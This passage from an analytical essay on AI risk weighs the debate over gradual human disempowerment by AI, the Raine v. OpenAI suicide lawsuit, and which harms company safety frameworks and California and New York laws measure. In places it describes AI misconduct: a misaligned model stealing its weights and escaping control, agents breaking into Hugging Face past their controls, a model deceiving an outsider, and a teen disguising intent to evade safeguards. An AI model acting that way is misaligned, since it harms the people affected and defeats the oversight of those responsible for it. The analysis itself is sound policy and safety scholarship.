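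In the comment *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replied that property protects people only while the state enforces their rights. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Another commenter, answering for Kulveit, pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer for ordinary people but less convincing for the elite, who would have far more wealth and closer ties to the government.

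They also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks that people with money will decide, as customers, what AI systems produce, and that others will copy those who choose well. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want. His example is anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but, in his view, influence Elon Musk's opinions.

Kulveit also doubts that people who keep formal power will keep real power, and his example is the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how they do it or how the money is spent. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, opponents overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. If AI followed this pattern, it would take some countries by force and others would then surrender,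 which is closer to an ordinary takeover story. Historians could help by finding out how often rulers became figureheads without a fight.

The dispute matters most for the few dozen people who, by Davidson's count, control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them could ask a truthful assistant whether they were about to lose power, and AI could help them agree on how to prevent it. Similarly, a commenter on the forum post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve the whole problem.

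Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations, whose leaders often serve the organisation more than they direct it. He expects a government's AI systems to follow the interests of the state rather than the wishes of whoever holds office. He thinks making them obey the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. One of his co-authors adds that leaders may see the danger and accept it anyway, in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power before AI takes over.

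Each position calls for different evidence. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the story depend on misalignment or end with power in a few people's hands, so he would learn a lot from tests of AI models and records of who owns what. Kulveit expects trouble even from systems that do what their developers want, so good test results would reassure him much less. If AI advisers warned the leaders of a company or ministry that they were losing control of it, both Davidson and Kulveit would be interested in whether the leaders took decisions back or carried on because their rivals were doing the same.

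### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out conflict. In their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, but people have often organised against technology that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers now threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

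Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary by country. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock, and China's Communist Party has tight control over how companies use AI. If outcomes do vary, a global and permanent loss of control is less likely, because some countries could avoid it and others could learn from them. Kulveit could reply that countries that hold back will fall behind the rest, so these differences may not last.

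These examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that resistance will work. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. Writers have influence over film studios because the studios need scripts, and Kulveit expects this kind of dependence to disappear. Both accounts therefore predict strikes but differ over who wins. A study could compare strikes by workers AI could easily replace with strikes by workers it could not. If the first group kept winning, Kulveit's argument would lose one of its main supports.

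Davidson argues more generally that people could correct a gradual loss of control. A coup or a sudden AI takeover may leave no time to respond, but a gradual process gives people years to understand what is happening, with AI to help them. People have a strong reason to act if they all stand to lose. He also asks why the economy, culture and the state, which now serve people tolerably well, would not help one another continue to do so. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that public opinion may change until people believe they should hand over as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

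Successful resistance would make the evidence harder to interpret. If warnings led governments to protect jobs and keep people in charge, disempowerment would not happen, even though the danger might have been real. Governments might also act on a false belief. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less for politics than whether the public blames it. A critic who later cited a good outcome as evidence against the warnings would have to show that it did not result from the measures they prompted.

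### What would count against the claim

Davidson complains that Kulveit and his co-authors write too abstractly for him to judge how strong the pressures would be. He wants examples of harmful activities that competition would strongly reward. Without such detail, a defender could make the claim fit any data, for instance by treating falling wages as the start of disempowerment and rising wages as the comfort that keeps people from noticing it. But if a fall in wages makes someone more confident in the claim, the absence of a fall must make them less confident.

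Vague timing also makes the claim hard to refute. Suppose someone expects clear signs of lost influence within 50 years if the claim is true, with every year equally likely, and no such signs if it is false. Ten years without signs have a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true, so they lower a belief of 50% only to about 44%. If the person had expected the signs within 12 years, the same ten years would lower it to about 14%. Without any deadline, the claim is compatible with almost any number of uneventful years. This problem comes from how people state the claim rather than from its being structural, and a claim about future misalignment would have it too if nobody said when to expect the first signs.

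An absence of reported incidents is even weaker evidence, as in the example of the quiet year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The paper's examples are separate events that affect particular people, such as car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of private data. A company that replaces a department with software that works well has nothing to report. If every company did the same, the database might contain no more cases than before.

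Accumulative risk gives another reason for caution. In a simple example, the chance of an irreversible collapse is 1% a year if AI does no lasting damage. If small harms are building up, the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every year. The probability of ten years without a collapse is about 90% in the first case and 57% in the second. After ten such years, someone who initially gave the build-up a 50% chance should lower that to about 38%. But if harms are building up, the chance of collapse in the next year is 11%.

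More specific findings could count strongly against gradual disempowerment. Labour's share of income might recover in the industries that use AI most, which would weaken the first step of the argument. Governments that get little revenue from taxing work might prove as responsive to their citizens as other governments are. Neither finding would refute every version of the claim, but its defenders would have to give up a mechanism or explain why it had not operated. Duvenaud has mentioned a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much control people are losing. Its makers could answer much of the criticism by stating in advance which results would show that they were wrong.

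It may be best to measure whether people can take back the work and decisions they have delegated to AI, since Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way of reversing it. A tax office could run for a week without its AI systems, as hospitals practise for power cuts, and record how much work it completed and what that cost. If agencies could do this year after year, and sometimes took decisions back after a mistake despite the expense, they would still be in control however much they delegated. If each exercise went worse than the last, that would be evidence of growing dependence that no incident report had recorded.

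## Raine v. OpenAI and the dispute over the word "misuse"

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame the design of ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. The parents also argue that competition led OpenAI to release an unsafe product, which is a structural explanation.

### The case and where it stands

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August, as Watwe reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was careful. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, expanded on these claims in the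 *First Amended Complaint* that October. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son Adam's closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information that he acted on. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

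Both accounts are still allegations. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group. OpenAI had supported the move, which Matthew Raine opposed. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible.

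### Two meanings of "misuse"

OpenAI's answer, as quoted by PC Gamer, attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". This seems to be a fallback argument, because according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the company also doubts how far anyone can attribute the death to a "cause".

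Researchers who write about misuse risk usually have in mind people, such as scammers, who use an AI system to harm others. A teenager in distress, however, is someone the safeguards are supposed to protect. In a product liability case, misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend, whether or not the user is malicious. Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse in this sense, but any chair maker could foresee it.

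The Raines' lawyers say that under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Breaking the terms of use would therefore not defeat the family's claim if OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen such breaches. Adam's conduct could still matter as one cause among several, which the words "in part" leave open.

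OpenAI's terms of use may even help the family. They prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use. By May 2024, OpenAI had also published rules on how its models should respond to users who raised the subject, so it expected that some would.

OpenAI's argument about concealment is stronger. According to The Decoder, its lawyers say that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this depends partly on how often other users did the same and how easily it worked. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant, which would have made disguises more likely to work.

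In a Florida case, a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University, which would be misuse in the researchers' sense. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply on foreseeability, which is that it could not have known what he planned. In their own case, the Raines' lawyers try to rule out this reply by alleging that OpenAI's software had recorded their son's age and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

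The same fact can make a harm look more foreseeable while weakening the evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The Raines' lawyers cite Altman's September 2025 estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. An estimate that high makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable, although Altman gave it five months after Adam's death. But if so many users are already at risk, dozens of bereaved families would probably have troubling chat records even if ChatGPT made no difference. The number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT makes suicide more likely. Comparing similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT would provide better evidence.

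### The user's history and the safeguards

OpenAI's description focuses on what Adam wrote. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, so the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. The complete record is better evidence than either side's selection because it shows both the warnings and the replies that followed them.

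The two sides cite compatible numbers. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and each message tests it independently, the chance that it never fails over 377 messages is 0.99^377, or about 2%. A chatbot could therefore direct someone to help more than 100 times and still fail them badly on other occasions. The 377 flags are also uncertain, since the software was more than 90% confident about only 23 of them.

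Adam's history makes it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT, which helps OpenAI on causation. But it also makes him the kind of user the company wrote its safeguards for, so his history does little to show that the safeguards were good enough.

### Rules, tests and replies

The family's lawyers instead emphasise changes to OpenAI's rules for the model. They say that from 2022 ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide, that in May 2024 OpenAI told it not to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 the company took self-harm off its list of prohibited content. They argue that OpenAI made the changes to keep people using the product.

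The passages they quote are less one-sided than this summary. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously include a person saying they are unhappy. Under the 2024 rules, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources, and the 2025 rules still prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. A company might have written these rules to increase engagement or because it thought cutting off someone in distress was cruel. Internal discussions of the changes would be much better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the rules.

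The lawyers also point out that Adam's use rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. A worsening crisis could have caused the same rise. OpenAI could check by looking for a similar rise among other users who discussed suicide, because the rule change would have affected many of them at once.

Two test results may be the most informative evidence about the design. According to the complaint, OpenAI's published safety report on a later model, GPT-5, suggests that the company had tested Adam's model, GPT-4o, mainly with single questions. On those tests, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time. When OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns, the figure fell to 73.5%. The second set of questions may also have been harder, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the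 perfect score on single questions was not strong evidence of how GPT-4o would behave in conversations that lasted for hours.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This weakens the misuse description, because if the safeguards become less reliable during ordinary use, a user can get past them without doing anything clever.

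It also matters whether ChatGPT followed its rules. The family's lawyers write that it was "functioning exactly as designed", but also that its safeguards failed. OpenAI needed better rules if ChatGPT followed the ones it had, but better training and tests if ChatGPT broke them, in which case the failure looks more like misalignment. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". Comparing the transcripts with the rules in force at the time could show which explanation fits better, although the lawyers say the rules contradicted one another.

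### The race to release

The Raines' lawyers also give a structural account. They allege that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests. They say, citing press reports, that the company squeezed months of planned tests into a week. They also say that features such as flattery and a memory for personal details made people rely on the chatbot, and they connect these features to a rise in OpenAI's value from $86 billion to $300 billion.

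Evidence of competitive pressure would include release schedules, engagement targets and messages between executives and investors. Outsiders rarely see these documents, which is one reason it is hard to establish why Uber's engineers limited the brakes on their test car. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records. The lawyers who asked the court to join the cases expect to go through terabytes of data and question company officials under oath, so the litigation could produce unusually good evidence of this pressure.

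The launch date alone explains less than the lawyers suggest. Adam died almost 11 months after the launch, so OpenAI had time to run the tests it had missed. The launch also cannot directly explain the February 2025 rule change. A continuing wish to keep users engaged fits that change better but is harder to prove than a deadline.

Adam Raine's death does not clearly count as structural by the one-agent test. If the allegations are right, OpenAI could have made it less likely by testing longer conversations and ending the dangerous ones. Raine might have turned to a rival's chatbot, but nobody knows whether it would have responded the same way.

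Evidence of competition also serves a different purpose in court. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked at incentives to find causes beyond the individual engineer, while the Raines' lawyers use them to make one company look more culpable, because a commercial motive helps explain why it might have ignored a danger it knew about. The lawyers also name investors as defendants, alleging that these investors pushed for an early launch.

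The family asks for damages and for court orders requiring OpenAI to verify ages, end conversations about methods of suicide, alert parents and accept quarterly audits. The NTSB could direct most of its recommendations to public authorities, whereas these orders would apply to OpenAI and would not bind Google. A large award could still influence other companies by showing them what a similar case might cost.

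### Eight states and the company's own words

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that Florida had brought similar claims in June. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

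The states' main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The dispute is therefore about what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true, so the states do not need to establish why one teenager died, and a user's breach of the terms matters less. The states cite the company's nonprofit status, the age rating on its app and its promise of more computing power for safety research as examples of a misleading appearance of safety.

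Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Company records can show how much computing power went to safety research, but there is no agreed measure for "trustworthy and reliable", another description the states dispute. This gives a company that wants to avoid such suits a reason to keep its promises vague.

OpenAI also has a reason to disclose less, because its opponents can quote what it publishes. The Raines' lawyers rely on its test results and its admission about long conversations, and the states cite what it disclosed about the Hugging Face breach. Courts could reduce this problem by ordering companies to produce their internal records, regardless of what they have published.

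The deception claim covers misuse, accident and structural harms. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' examples include help with violence, dangerous medical advice and agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. A lawyer can present all of these as reasons a promise of safety was false, without deciding which category each belongs to. The states make a separate claim about collecting children's data without proper consent, which needs different evidence, such as what OpenAI did to find out users' ages.

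*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response, in which the company says it has built strong protections for young users and wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This call for industry-wide policies is a structural argument from a defendant. It is a sensible position on regulation, since teenagers can switch to a less careful product, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own product.

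### Grades of fault

The legal scale from the debate over the Uber crash, which runs from intent down to pure accident, also applies to this case. The Raines' lawyers make claims at several levels of that scale.

| Level | What the plaintiffs have to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The product was defective and contributed to the harm, even if the company was careful | The chatbot's replies; safer designs the company could have used |
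| Negligence | A reasonable company would have taken more care | Tests the company could have run; warnings it should have heeded |
| Conscious disregard | The company knew of the danger and went ahead | What executives knew, and when |
| Deliberate aid | Someone deliberately helped or encouraged a suicide | Signs of purpose |

The claim of deliberate aid looks hardest to prove. OpenAI's rules prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging self-harm, which is evidence that the company did not want this outcome, whatever ChatGPT wrote. Even so, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four related cases in which families use California's law against deliberately aiding suicide to support negligence claims, on the theory that breaking such a law is itself a failure of care.

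Conscious disregard is more plausible, but it depends largely on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. If it knew before April 2025, its decision to keep offering GPT-4o to teenagers was arguably reckless. If it found out that summer, the decision was at most negligent. The August 2025 post says only that the company had learned this "over time". The states are less precise about blame. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes their phrase "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct", which combines two different grades of fault.

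Strict liability does not depend on what anyone knew, but it applies only to products. Tyson & Mendes, a law firm, says the Raines' suit appears to be the first to test whether the law can treat a chatbot like a consumer product. If the court decides it can't, the family will have to rely more on evidence of carelessness. Here the category would affect which evidence matters, because a legal rule depends on it.

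Unlike the threefold split, the legal scale lets lawyers judge each party separately, so a user can break the rules and the company can still be negligent for failing to expect it. The scale is less useful for structural risk. If several companies each test a little less because the others do, each may look no worse than its competitors. A court can still find that an entire industry takes too little care, but only after someone has sued a particular company over a specific harm. Strict liability comes closer to a structural remedy, since every company would have to pay for harm from its defective products, which would reduce the advantage of saving money on tests. That would help with injuries and deaths, but much less with harms such as the slow loss of privacy, where it is hard to identify a victim or a defective product.

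## What company safety plans and state laws choose to measure

Companies and legislatures that write safety rules, unlike courts, have to decide which harms to look for before any occur. Most have chosen sudden, large events that investigators could trace to one AI model, which leaves out most slow structural harms.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues consider only severe harms, which they define as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They sort risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) according to which measures would reduce them. In misuse, the adversary is a person, so a developer can restrict access and monitor users. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, so the developer has to train it better and treat it as an untrusted insider. Mistakes involve no adversary,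 and ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of them. Structural risks come from incentives and culture, and each may need its own remedy.

This plan groups risks by the intervention that addresses them. Shah and colleagues say the areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and don't cover everything. In their example, a misaligned system gets a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would respond with measures against both misuse and misalignment, so nobody has to decide which of the two the theft was.

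The plan addresses only two of the four areas. It leaves out mistakes on the grounds that they are much less likely to cause severe harm, though it considers one exception, military use, where competition could lead armies to deploy AI despite the danger. It leaves out structural risks because they are a much larger group with no single technical solution. Reducing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create, and people may disagree about what would count as a solution. Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2019 for looking beyond the last step before a harm, co-wrote the plan, so the team surely knew the case for including structural risks.

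These are good reasons for a developer not to lead the work, but they don't show that structural risks are small. Shah and colleagues also say that the causes of structural risks act slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. That is reassuring only if someone is watching and able to act, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to stop people from acting even when they see the danger.

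The point about time gives the plan a second definition of structural risk, which requires a slow cause. The first definition is close to the one-agent test. If thousands of trading programs reacted to one another and crashed a market within minutes, the crash would meet only the first definition.

Shah and colleagues place loss of control in more than one risk area. They class it as misalignment when an AI system actively escapes its developer's control, and as structural when AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities, for which they cite Kulveit's paper. A loss of control could also involve misuse, as when a criminal helps a system steal its weights. Shah and colleagues' plan includes tests for sudden loss of control, which they think can be judged from the model alone, but leaves the gradual kind to others.

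Under a company safety plan, testing for misuse starts with a description of how an attacker could use a model to do severe harm. The developer then chooses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would greatly help such an attacker. It would be unethical to let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so the developer uses substitute tasks and decides which score on them represents the threshold. A model that scores below the threshold needs no special safeguards. If it scores above, the developer adds safeguards and asks a team to try to break them. Because developers cannot test constantly, they also set a warning score below the threshold to give themselves time to prepare.

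This procedure requires a particular model to test. If a harm results from how thousands of companies use many different models, no single model's score will show it.

### What puts a risk on the list

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well.

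OpenAI prioritized risks that are "plausible", "measurable", "severe", "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. It reportedly based these criteria partly on Meta's. The main difference is that OpenAI added "measurable"; it also uses "severe" where Meta uses "catastrophic".

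Gradual disempowerment does poorly on several of OpenAI's criteria.

| Criterion | Whether gradual disempowerment meets it |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Arguably. Kulveit and his co-authors explain how it could happen, but Davidson finds the explanation too abstract |
| Measurable | Not by testing a model before release, although economic and political statistics could show some signs |
| Severe | Yes, if it ends in extinction. Lost political influence has no death toll or price |
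| Net new (not possible with older tools) | Partly. Workers and citizens have lost influence before, but not everywhere at once |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | It is not instantaneous, and it is irremediable only if people cannot reverse it |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In a $30 trillion economy, a fall of one percentage point in labour's share of income would cost workers $300 billion a year. But if company owners gained the same amount, total income would not change, and an economist might not call the workers' loss damage.

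The last criterion seems to exclude slow harms until it is too late to prevent them, because a harm can be remedied as long as people can still take back control. Still, OpenAI lists biological attacks before any have happened, so a good forecast is enough to meet the criterion. But Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether the loss of control would be permanent, and there is little evidence to settle the question.

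"Measurable" is the most troublesome criterion because, unlike the other four, it depends on which tests people have developed as well as on the harm itself. A risk can fail it because nobody has funded the research, and if a company mainly funds research on the risks it already lists, the others will stay unmeasured. Measurement can be expensive even for a risk that everyone takes seriously, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

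Coggins and colleagues object that a capability doesn't have to be measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable to enable severe harm. They are right, but a company still needs some way to choose among capabilities. It could reasonably keep "measurable" as a condition for setting a threshold and drop it as a condition for studying the risk.

### Three kinds of risk out of 24

Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2025 framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found that the framework prioritizes evaluating capabilities related to only three: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and failures of governance. It calls for some research, but no systematic evaluation, on another three: AI systems that pursue their own goals, systems that are not capable or robust enough, and competition between developers. It permits evaluation of the other 18,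 including loss of privacy, false information and worse jobs, but does not call for it.

Coggins and colleagues counted governance failure as a structural risk that OpenAI evaluates, because OpenAI tests whether its models could speed up AI research so much that existing oversight would no longer be sufficient. But these tests measure what a model can do, so they would not detect a governance failure such as a regulator having too few staff.

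The 24 kinds of risk differ greatly in size, so the count does not show that OpenAI ignores seven eighths of the danger. A framework for severe harm should leave some of these risks out. OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, made-up facts and several other problems outside the framework.

A stronger criticism is that the framework does not guarantee the evaluations it asks for. The chief executive decides how much money and staff the evaluations get and can act without the company's Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse such decisions, but when Coggins and colleagues wrote, the chief executive helped lead the board committee responsible for safety.

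One of the 18 kinds is "overreliance and unsafe use", which is close to what Adam Raine's parents allege. OpenAI published the framework in the month Adam died. One death is far below its threshold for severe harm, so even following the framework perfectly would not have required OpenAI to test long conversations.

In the framework, competition appears mainly as a possible reason to relax safeguards. If another developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability, OpenAI may lower its safeguards on that capability. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

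This reasoning is structural, as it is with open-weight models, because OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm once attackers can get help elsewhere. But the rule could do harm if every developer adopted it. Suppose nine developers have safeguards that stop 99% of harmful requests, and a tenth developer's safeguards stop only 90%. If the nine lowered theirs to 91%, they would let through nine times as many harmful requests, though each would still have stronger safeguards than the tenth. Each could argue that a determined attacker would have used the tenth developer's model anyway.

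Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken everyone's standards over time. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks start from fixed lists of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

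### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

New laws have since changed OpenAI's list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of serious risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

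Harmful manipulation includes election interference and other campaigns to influence public opinion. OpenAI has set danger levels for the other three risks but not for this one, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. A risk can therefore be on the list even if nobody knows how to test for it before release. OpenAI could likewise track overreliance among users without first agreeing on what score would be dangerous.

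The definition of loss of control is narrower than Google DeepMind's use of the term. It covers cases where people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so it would not clearly apply if people could still shut down every model but their economy no longer worked without the models.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Because this baseline is fixed, OpenAI should notice if small increases add up over many releases. Developers can miss this when they compare each model only with the last one.

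OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Uncertainty can therefore lead to stronger safeguards, but only for listed risks.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One reason was that the model Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The other was the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

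Any rule that links monitoring to an estimate of capability has a weakness, because a model whose capability is underestimated also goes unmonitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for all its most capable models. The monitoring should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

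The old thresholds remained in use during the rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. A safety case requires the developer to argue that training is safe, whereas a threshold allows training to continue until a test shows danger.

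In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's measures by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it guards against both misuse and misalignment. Evidence about a model therefore matters well before the public can use it, which is sensible after a breach during testing. But the stages follow one developer's model, so they are poorly suited to harms that many developers' models cause together.

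### Fifty people and a single incident

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

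Under this definition, helping a terrorist make a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk, but helping a criminal with a cyberattack does not if the criminal closely supervises the model. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, gives using AI to "coordinate cyberattacks" as an example of a catastrophic risk, but whether it qualifies under the bill depends on how much a person is involved.

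Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

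Only the fourth kind of incident can happen without harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators addressed opponents' concerns partly by narrowing some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Few of the cases discussed so far would clearly qualify.

| Case | Whether a developer would have to report it |
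|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project | Probably not. AISI found no harm, and the model deceived an outsider, not its developer |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear. They got around OpenAI's controls, but they would also have to have used deception, outside a test designed to produce it |
| The death of Adam Raine | Probably not. His parents do not allege that ChatGPT escaped anyone's control, and one death is below the threshold for a catastrophe |
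| Gradual disempowerment | No. There is no single incident |

Because SB 53 requires a single incident, it can exclude even a large number of deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT contributed to one in a hundred of the 1,500 weekly suicides in Altman's estimate. That would be 15 deaths a week, or 780 a year, more than 15 times the law's threshold. They would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 because each would follow from a separate conversation. They would also fall outside the three kinds of conduct the law covers.

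A slow harm could still meet the definition if one model caused it. For example, if an escaped model stole more than $1 billion from thousands of bank accounts over a year, the thefts might count as a single incident. Structural harms don't qualify because they result from the actions of many firms and systems, and often nobody commits a crime.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed that June set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and did not explicitly require the harm to come from a single incident. It also covered events that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights, if they showed an increased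 risk of such harm. But the harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a crime by a model acting with little human involvement, so a slow structural harm would not have qualified either.

These definitions affect what anyone can learn from the reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Few events qualify, so a year without reports might have a probability of 0.90 if the danger from AI is high and 0.98 if it is low. In that case, someone who thought high danger was 50% likely should lower their estimate only to about 48% after such a year. An empty summary would provide almost no evidence about structural risk.

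The law also requires an annual review, but only of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers. Legislators could still amend the definition of a catastrophe, but the law doesn't require any official to recommend changes to it.

### Whether others can watch the rest

A developer can defend these choices by arguing that it should concentrate on what it can measure and control. If a model scores too high on a hacking test, the company can delay its release the same week. It has no comparable response to a fall in labour's share of income, and few people would want an AI company to decide how a country divides its income. A long list of vague risks could also distract its staff from the few they can act on.

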